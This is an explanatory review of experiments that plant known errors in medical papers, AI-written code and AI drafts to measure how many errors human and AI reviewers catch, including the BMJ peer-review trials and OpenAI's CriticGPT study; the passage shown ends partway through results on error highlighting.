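# Human Detection of Planted Factual Errors in Long AI-Written Text

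## How planting errors measures what reviewers miss

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and automated research tools, write long texts that mix true statements with false ones. Researchers call the false or unsupported statements hallucinations and mostly rely on people to find them. Reviewers mark the errors they find, and researchers treat those marks as the truth, or gold standard, when they score models or automatic checkers. Researchers also use the marks to calculate a model's hallucination rate, the share of its claims or outputs that reviewers judge false or unsupported. A claim is one statement that a person can check, usually a sentence or part of one.

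The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the reviewers notice mistakes. To measure this, researchers add known mistakes, called planted errors, to a text and count how many the reviewers catch without knowing where they are. Natural errors are ones the model or author made unprompted, and nobody knows for certain in advance that they are there. Researchers have planted errors in medical manuscripts, program code, radiology reports and short chatbot answers, but seldom in long AI-written text.

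### Why annotation hides its own misses

If a reviewer marks four errors in a report, a colleague can check those four marks and calculate their precision, the share that are real errors. But this check reveals nothing about the errors the reviewer missed, because an unmarked claim looks the same whether the reviewer checked it and found it true or never checked it.

The usual safeguard is a second annotator. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact*, a study of long research reports written by AI, that agreement between annotators "fails to detect shared blind spots". Two people who lack the same knowledge, or who skim the same dense paragraph, can miss the same error and still agree.

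Later checks sometimes find errors that reviewers missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked DeFacto, a collection of human-marked errors, by having a language model propose further candidates for annotators to accept or reject. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. If the additions are sound, the original list held at most 76% of the errors, since the model may have missed some too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used AI critics to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless".

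Re-checks of this kind show that people miss errors, but not how many they miss in total. They can also be biased towards the AI. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settling disagreements between human labels and AI checkers mostly sided with the AI, even when the human label was the majority vote of several experts. The AI's detailed written reasons may have swayed them.

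Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, faced the same problem with an AI annotator. The annotator read long model-written answers and labelled names, dates, citations and similar details as real or fabricated. A person independently labelled 50 of the details it had picked out and agreed with it on 84%. That sample could not include details the annotator had never picked out, so the check measured precision but not misses. To count the misses, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 known errors. The annotator caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

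### Recall and false alarms

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of a text's errors that reviewers catch. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that they wrongly mark as errors. Suppose experimenters plant five errors in an AI-written report of 40 claims, and assume for now that the other 35 claims are correct. A reviewer flags three of the planted errors and two of the correct claims.

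| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Correct claims | 2 | 33 | 35 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 2/35, or about 6%. Both figures are needed, because a reviewer who flags all 40 claims has perfect recall but a false alarm rate of 100%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. This reviewer judged 36 of the 40 claims correctly, or 90%, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 87.5%.

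If a reviewer catches three of five planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their underlying recall runs from about 15% to 95%. A usable estimate therefore needs many more planted errors, spread over several texts and reviewers.

Some of the 35 supposedly correct claims may also be wrong, because an AI-written report can contain natural errors. If one of the two "false alarms" was really a natural error, the reviewer was right to flag it and the false alarm rate is 1/34. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing narrow claims with explicit citations as their true items, and having both a language model and a person confirm them against the source. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. It planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and computed recall on those alone, so mistakes the papers already contained don't affect the recall figure, but this method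 gives no false alarm rate.

Results also depend heavily on the reviewer's task. In an open search, the reviewer reads the whole text and must notice errors unaided. McAleese and colleagues gave programmers this task with AI-written code. In a directed check, the reviewer sees one claim and judges whether it is true. Huang and colleagues used directed checks on 40 claims sampled from each long report.

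In an open search, a reviewer can miss a planted error by passing over the false claim or by considering it and judging it to be true. A directed check sends the reviewer to the claim, which removes the first kind of failure. Its recall should therefore be higher, other things equal, but it is weak evidence of what someone reading the report from start to finish would have noticed.

A directed check also can't easily test for omissions, where something important has been left out, because there is no sentence to show the reviewer. Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten long, human-written psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review the papers in an open search. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

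### Design choices that move the result

Two experimenters can give the same reviewers the same text and get very different recall, depending on how they set up the test.

How many errors reviewers miss depends most obviously on how hard the errors are to spot, and whoever writes the errors controls that. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of short clinical texts with planted errors. For most of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds took plausible wrong options from medical board exams and wrote them into the case descriptions. For the rest, medical students altered real hospital notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful doctor can catch such a contradiction from the note alone, but would need outside knowledge to catch a wrong date that nothing else in the text contradicts.

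Language models can write the errors more cheaply than people can, but someone has to check that they are errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), human judges accepted as valid 90% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted into scientific papers and 97% of those from GPT-5. Without such a check, a reviewer who correctly leaves an invalid "error" unflagged is counted as having missed it.

Larger errors are also easier to detect. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Similarly, lay readers of AI-written text in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) rated passages with minor planted errors as more accurate than passages with major ones. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower recall by choosing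 the size of the errors, which makes a recall figure hard to interpret without examples of them.

People miss a larger fraction of errors when prevalence, the share of items under review that contain an error, is low. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, which Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Extra annotators help only when the typical annotator is more likely right than wrong. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

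Planting errors raises their prevalence. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where the images workers labelled were mixed with known-answer images that came with feedback. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the known-answer images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the other images, where the share stayed at 20%. It is uncertain whether the same holds for readers of long text, since hidden planted errors usually come without feedback. If it does, reviewers will look more vigilant on a report with many planted errors than they would be on an ordinary one.

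Warnings probably also raise recall. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning about hallucinations lowered readers' accuracy ratings for the false passages but not for the genuine ones. Recall among warned readers may therefore overstate recall among people who open an AI-written report with no particular suspicion. Huang and colleagues went further than a general warning by telling their specialists that the claims included hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

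Some reviewers have access to sources. McAleese and colleagues, for example, let their programmers run the code and consult reference manuals. A reviewer without sources has to rely on memory and on contradictions inside the text, so even an attentive specialist can miss a false detail that is consistent with the rest. Even with sources, a reviewer with 40 claims and one afternoon may be able to check only a few. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim in a research report can take hours.

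A reviewer's score also depends on the rule for giving credit. If reviewers only have to say that the 40-claim report contains an error somewhere, the reviewer in the example gets full marks, and would get them even if the two mistaken flags were the only ones raised. Ben Abacha and colleagues scored two doctors under both kinds of rule, on notes that each held at most one error. The doctors were right about whether a note contained an error in 79.6% and 71.6% of cases. When they also had to identify the faulty sentence, their scores fell to 65.9% and 66.8%. These figures are accuracies over faulty and correct notes together, not recall. About half of the notes in the test set contained an error, so a coin toss would have scored around 50% under the lenient rule. McAleese and colleagues were stricter and checked whether a review described the specific planted bug.

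Rewarding reviewers for noticing an error is also different from rewarding them for acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed noticeably less with planted errors than with correct AI ratings, so by that measure they were fairly good at spotting bad ratings. But after seeing the AI's ratings, they revised their own only 21% of the time when the AI's was a planted error, little more than the 17% when it was correct.

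### Are planted errors as hard to find as natural ones?

The method comes from software testing. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed seeding programs with known errors. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits Mills with suggesting the idea first and compares it to wildlife counts, in which biologists tag some fish, release them and count how many turn up in the next catch.

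In one of its examples, a program holds 80 natural errors and the experimenters add 20. A programmer then finds 25 errors, six of them planted. Recall on the planted errors is 6/20, or 30%, and if the programmer found natural errors at the same rate, the 19 natural finds imply a total of about 63. Had one fewer of the 25 been a planted error, the estimate would have been exactly 80. (The same division can correct a hallucination rate for errors that annotators missed.)

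The 1977 report also describes a variant that requires no planted errors. Two programmers search independently, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate the total number of errors. The same method could estimate how many errors ordinary annotators miss. But if some errors are hard for everyone, both searchers find mostly the easy ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. High agreement between annotators can hide missed errors for the same reason.

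Planting gets around that problem, but recall of planted errors equals recall of natural ones only if both are equally hard to find. The 1977 report acknowledged that this assumption "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test, in which researchers made 408 versions of 17 independently written programs, each version with one planted error. Planted and natural errors both ranged widely in difficulty, which the researchers took as support for treating the two as roughly comparable. However, errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and occasionally a planted error repaired a natural one.

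Even when each planted error is realistic, recall can be misleading if the mix of planted errors differs from the mix the model makes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of misread studies. If the planted errors are split equally between the two types, the reviewer's recall is 60%. But if 90% of the model's own errors are misread studies and 10% are wrong numbers, the same reviewer catches only 36% of them.

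It is unclear whether planted errors are usually easier or harder to catch than natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), an automatic checker of database answers stopped at least 70% of each kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. McAleese and colleagues, however, found that people had more trouble spotting planted bugs than natural ones that a person had already caught.

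Experimenters can narrow the gap by reporting recall for each type of error and by copying mistakes that models really make. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on a pilot study of real model failures. This is probably the most realistic approach available, but it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

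## Peer reviewers and errors planted in medical manuscripts

Medical journals were testing human readers with planted errors long before AI-written reports existed. Their editors wanted to know how many errors peer review missed. In peer review, outside experts read a submitted paper, comment on it and advise the editor whether to publish. Baxt and colleagues (1998) ran such an experiment with reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee and colleagues (1998) published one from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, which later repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In all of these experiments, the reviewers read long, human-written papers without being told where the errors were.

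### How many errors reviewers caught

Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers mentioned two of the eight on average, a recall of 25%. Smith (1997), then editor of the *BMJ*, reported in his editorial *Peer review* that no reviewer found more than five and 16% found none.

To test two proposed reforms, the experiment hid the authors' names from some reviewers and required some to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected the number of errors reviewers found, and group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Hiding the names did seem to affect recommendations. Reviewers who weren't given the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0), even though they found about as many weaknesses. Rejection rates are therefore a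 poor substitute for counting the errors reviewers find.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the later *BMJ* trial, tested training for reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, all on ways of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

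In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the 607 reviewers of the first paper detected an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors, or 29%, before training.

| Group | Major errors caught in second paper (of 9) | Major errors caught in third paper (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

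Trained reviewers found roughly one more error than untrained reviewers on the second paper. On the third, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Even the highest average in the table is only 37% of the planted errors.

The untrained group's scores also show how much error detection depends on the paper. This group did worse on the second paper than reviewers had done on the first, even though weaker reviewers had tended to drop out in between. Those who left after one review had caught an average of 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. The second paper's errors were probably harder to spot.

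Haste doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, whether or not they had been trained, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials. The same review pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no clear effect on the quality of peer reviews.

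*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors reviewers caught in the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4 (the square root of 9 × 0.29 × 0.71). The extra spread suggests that reviewers differed in skill, effort, or the share of noticed errors they wrote down.

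### Which errors they caught

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. This means that the method of assigning patients to groups could make the groups differ from the start, a basic flaw that people who assess trials learn to look for. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper mentioned it, compared with over 60% of those who rejected one. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

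A paper's conclusion can also change how many errors reviewers find. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The researchers prepared two versions of one trial report, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the identical methods higher marks in the positive version.

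### Do reviewers stop after one fatal flaw?

These counts include only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to list more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting participant in the eight-error experiment and later described it in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Greenhalgh had told the *BMJ* that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers had also written a quick paragraph to "hole the paper below the waterline" and returned to their day jobs. Schroter and colleagues conceded that some of their reviewers may have stopped early.

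This must explain some of the missing errors, but it can't easily explain why 16% of reviewers in Greenhalgh's experiment found none of the eight, because they would have had to reject the paper for something other than the planted errors.

The reviewers in the later trial who did not recommend rejection are more informative. They had not found a flaw they thought warranted rejection, so they had less reason to stop looking for errors, yet they caught fewer than the reviewers who rejected the paper. On the first paper, their recall was therefore below the overall average of 29%. However, missing the errors is partly why they didn't reject the paper, so their recall probably understates what a typical reviewer can do. The recall of those who rejected it may also understate their ability, because they may have stopped early.

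A better test is to ask readers to list errors without giving a verdict. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) did this with a published, human-written paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure, whose errors had not been planted. The researchers counted 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not all be true, such as a percentage that is impossible in a group of 200 patients. They asked 260 readers to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies, without saying what or where they were. The readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of the readers found none.

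That figure is too low to apply to peer reviewers. Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes. Many also strayed from the task. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the errors. So low recall doesn't depend on reviewers stopping once they have seen enough to reject a paper.

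### What carries over to AI-written text

The *BMJ* experiments resemble checking a long AI-written report in some important ways. The reviewers were experts who had to review a whole paper and notice the errors unaided. Experiments on AI-written text rarely combine all three conditions.

Peer reviewers, however, give the editor a judgement on the paper and can reasonably leave out lesser faults. Hallucination annotators are supposed to mark every false claim, so they would probably record more of what they notice. A recall of 25% or 30% is therefore likely to be too low an estimate for annotators who read with similar care.

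Errors in an AI-written report, however, may be harder to detect than the ones Schroter and colleagues planted. Theirs were methodological, and a reviewer can often spot a bad method from the paper's own description of it. An invented citation or a wrong date may look sound until somebody looks it up. If experts overlook flaws that are visible on the page, they are unlikely to do better on errors they can find only by checking other sources.

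The effect of having a human author is harder to determine. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and discovered that their test paper came from a published article. Some of them assumed that it must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. Beliefs about a text's origin can evidently make reviewers more or less careful. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, hiding the authors' names made no difference to the number of errors found, but the reviewers still knew that they were reading a person's work, so the experiment can't show how they would have read a paper by a machine.

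The test papers were also worse than anything the *BMJ* would normally send its reviewers, as Schroter and colleagues noted. If people become less vigilant when errors are rare, as the students sorting blood cells did, reviewers might catch an even smaller share of the errors in a mostly accurate report.

### AI reviewers given the same kind of test

In 2026, Litvak applied the same design to AI reviewers of psychology papers. The 100 planted errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical mistakes to conclusions that went further than the evidence supported. The first set of errors was far too easy for the models, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reviewer would notice, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

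The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The weakest, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different systems missed different errors, and together they caught 93, all but the seven omissions. No system flagged, for example, that Litvak had removed from one paper the details of the study's pre-registration (a public plan filed in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the ones that worked.

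Pooling human readers also has limits. One of the discrepancies in Cole and colleagues' heart paper implied that a patient had a negative score on a scale of heart-failure severity, which is impossible, and all 260 readers missed it. If each reader had independently had a 4.7% chance of spotting it, which was the average across all the discrepancies, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about four in a million. Some errors are much harder to spot than average, and adding more readers of the same kind does little to find them.

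The best AI system's 71% is not directly comparable to the 25% to 37% for the *BMJ*'s reviewers, because the papers and the errors were different and Litvak did not give the test to any human reviewers. The AI systems also wrote much more than a person would. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and a list that long is more likely to include any particular error. In general, the systems that commented more also caught more errors.

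Litvak did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of those comments were wrong. If each of the 71 catches took one comment, any number of the other 441 could have identified real problems in the original papers, so between 14% and 100% of the comments could have been correct. The count of catches is also slightly uncertain, because Litvak used a language model to match comments to planted errors and spot-checked only a few of the results.

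*To Err Is Human* does give a precision figure, but for a different AI checker. Its researchers reviewed 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker's recall on planted errors was lower, at 60%. Its precision is a poor guide to that of Litvak's systems, because it was more cautious than they needed to be. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and a second model removed findings it judged to be false alarms.

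The 263 confirmed mistakes are also evidence about human reviewers, since they were natural errors in 60 long technical papers that had all passed peer review and been published. Most were minor, and reviewers might have noticed some without mentioning them. But the researchers judged 86 to be potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The sample leans towards flawed papers, because the researchers chose only those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake.

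## Paid programmers and bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on human reviewers' judgements, so it has a practical reason to measure what they miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, contractors compare and rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. If the contractors overlook an error, training can reward the answer that contains it.

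### Misleading summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe an early OpenAI experiment in which contractors summarised one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting, in a paragraph or less. The contractors wrote an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one, whose flaw was meant to be serious but slow to find. Some misleading summaries contradicted a detail buried in the passage, while others left out something important. The contractors also noted the intended flaw.

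Other contractors then listed every fault they could find, with the passage in front of them and no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points. When they could also see eight critiques written by a language model, they found it 45% of the time. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when the contractors worked without the critiques and 71% when they had them, so the higher detection rate did not come from less careful criticism.

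The passages were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and the contractors were told to read only as much as they needed. This may have lowered their recall, particularly for flaws they could find only by reading the whole passage.

### How OpenAI planted the bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with Python code that ChatGPT had written. They were developing CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in a model's answers. The procedure had five steps:

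1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead returned the same list several times, so that changing one changed them all.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the altered code and, if it spotted the bug, made the bug trickier. The critic was supposed to miss each bug at least once in three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
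4. Other contractors reviewed the altered code in an open search, and so did the AI critics.
5. Raters read the description of the bug and scored each review on whether it had pointed the bug out. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the review.

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for "long-form and open-ended tasks", where there is no answer key. Raters comparing two reviews of an ordinary answer may be unable to check an obscure criticism, or may not notice that both reviews omit something important. A planted bug gives raters one thing a good review must mention. Raters agreed with each other more often about whether a review mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive.

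The same reasoning applies to a long factual report, but the code in this experiment was short. In the training data, answers with planted bugs averaged 396 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and 95% were no longer than 660. Each bug could also be pointed out in one place. OpenAI's 2024 summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, lists both as limitations, the second because real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

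The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check whether the edits were detectable. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace, but larger models did better.

### What the programmers missed

The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline tasks, but did so only 4% of the time.

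Despite these favourable conditions, they caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues published the three catch rates as a bar chart without printed values, so the exact human rate is not available. Another of their charts, which covers only the AI critics, shows catch rates of very roughly 70% to 80%.

The design probably didn't favour the AI critics. Contractors had screened the bugs against an AI critic, which should have made them harder for similar models to find. CriticGPT had trained on planted bugs and might have learned what they look like, but ordinary ChatGPT had no such training and still did better than people.

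McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the human shortfall. The most important was that the programmers wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, so they had fewer chances to name the planted bug. They may also have noticed some problems without recording them, as peer reviewers probably did. Second, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Third, some of the bugs were very hard to spot. More time might produce longer reviews, but it would be less help to a programmer who doesn't know how a library is supposed to behave.

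These contractors were typical of OpenAI's workforce at the time, and the researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models. Human performance in code review varies widely. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that software inspections found a median of 30% of defects, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%.

More recently, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 human-written programs of 75 to 528 lines. Professional developers working unaided in an open search found a median of 50% of the problems in a program. However, most of these problems were faults that make a program harder to maintain, such as duplicated code, rather than bugs.

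### Planted bugs and bugs people had already caught

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had scored low during ordinary training work while pointing out a clear problem. Human reviews were more often comprehensive for this code than for code with planted bugs, even though raters judged the planted bugs more severe. Severe errors are usually easier to notice, as the experts in *EduPanel* found with badly wrong ratings, but the contractors who planted the bugs had worked to make severe ones inconspicuous.

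Somebody had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, and bugs that one person catches tend to be easier for the next person to catch. The result therefore does not show that planted bugs are harder to catch than natural bugs in general.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Any reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each easy error and a 20% chance of catching each hard one, so true recall is 50%. On average, the first reviewer finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones. If researchers use those 50 as their test set, a second reviewer will catch an average of 32 easy errors and 2 hard ones, and appear to have a recall of 34/50, or 68%.

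More generally, let *m* be the average chance of catching an error and *v* the variance of that chance across errors. If reviewers work independently and find the same errors hard, the second reviewer's measured recall will be *m* + *v*/*m*. An error set built from what humans caught therefore overstates human recall by *v*/*m*, which is zero only if all errors are equally hard. It also contains none of the errors that nobody can find.

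Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, provide good evidence that the bugs people catch are easier to find than the ones they miss. They collected 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged into the project. In the other half, developers found the bug only after the merge. The researchers then asked AI systems to review the changes without telling them there was a bug.

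In its top five comments, the best system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those that had got through review. All ten models did worse on the second group, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Differences in the kinds of code change may explain part of the gap, but a benchmark made only from reviewers' comments would still have overstated every model's performance.

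Bugs that developers discover later don't include the ones that nobody noticed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 240 code changes with 739 comments by human reviewers. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, spotted only 10% of the issues that people had reported. But about 40% of its additional comments raised meaningful issues, so the human list was far from complete.

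A fairer comparison between planted and natural errors needs natural errors identified without relying on reviewers. Mahmud (2026) made such a comparison in *RTLReviewBench*, using short pieces of code that describe computer hardware. AI code generators had produced the natural bugs, which Mahmud confirmed by simulating the circuits. Each planted bug was an automatic change to a single operator in correct code, such as a reversed comparison. On the same 42 designs, twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%).

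Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, at least for AI reviewers. A changed operator may stand out, whereas a model's own mistake is in code that the model generated to look right. OpenAI's contractors made a much harder test by revising their bugs until a critic sometimes missed them. How experimenters create the errors therefore matters more than whether the errors are planted.

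Mahmud found that even simulation had mislabeled six correct pieces of code as buggy. They had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, and they made up half of all the apparent misses before they were removed. Nobody can simulate a long factual report, so a comparison this clean would be difficult to make for hallucinations.

### Reviewing with an AI critic

McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors CriticGPT's review as a draft to edit. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred the edited reviews to unaided human ones about 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to the human ones 63% of the time. The contractors mainly removed false alarms and did not make CriticGPT's reviews more comprehensive. The AI critics invented many more bugs and raised many more trivial complaints than people did, and the teams' reviews still contained more of both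 than unaided human reviews. OpenAI acknowledged that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. Most of the "flawless" training answers in which it found errors were not programming tasks. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Some of the difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers people reviewed again, though that selection is itself useful.

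Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy on difficult programming-competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, without running the code.

AI help can also change how people search. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a ChatGPT review that listed, on average, 42% of the planted problems. Those developers found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers working alone and added ChatGPT's finds, they should have reached about 71%, assuming the two sets of finds were independent (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Instead, they mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on, and they saved no time. The researchers suggested showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

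This is a reason to be cautious about estimates of what people and AI could catch together. Yang and colleagues calculated that human reviewers and the best AI system would jointly catch 82.1% of the bugs in their collection. They counted all the bugs that people had caught, plus the 64.2% of missed bugs that the AI found. The calculation assumes that people would have caught just as many bugs after reading the AI's comments. The researchers also deliberately chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so the human share was set at half of the collection by design.

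AI reviewers have improved quickly since CriticGPT. On the same collection, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of bugs, while Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 71.9%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on code from two large private projects, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

False alarms remain a problem for many models. Across all the designs in the hardware benchmark, Mahmud's twelve AI reviewers rejected 24% of the correct pieces of code and missed only 4% of the faulty ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 59%, depending on the model.

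In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI described a newer code reviewer and wrote that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use. They gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure does not measure precision, since people can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, and it does not account for bugs that the tool missed. One test of recall used only issues that people had already identified, and the researchers acknowledged that it could not be used to determine whether any new findings were correct.

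Whatever balance developers choose, someone still has to decide which of the AI's findings are right. Huang and colleagues later gave this task to specialists, who audited an AI checker's verdicts on research reports.

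## Office workers and errors planted in AI drafts

Unlike code reviewers, who know that their job is to find faults, office workers who use a chatbot usually have a document to finish, and they catch the chatbot's errors only if they notice them while writing. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment on this at the consulting firm Accenture. The experiment involved 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024).

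### Highlighting errors in company profiles

Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, each of which normally takes one to two hours without AI. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts used to generate it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source. This was in effect an open search through AI-written text, although they were asked to write summaries, not list errors. Gosline and colleagues do not say how long the ChatGPT texts were.

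The researchers randomly assigned participants to see text with no highlighting, with orange and blue highlighting, or with orange, blue and purple highlighting. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, which appeared below the text. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt, internal databases or public sources.

| | No highlighting | Orange and blue | All three colours |
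|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than people with it, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These percentages only compare the numbers of misses, so we can't calculate from them what share of the errors either group caught. The 31% figure would be the same if people without highlighting missed 13.1% of the errors and people with it missed 10%, or if they missed 65.5% and 50%.

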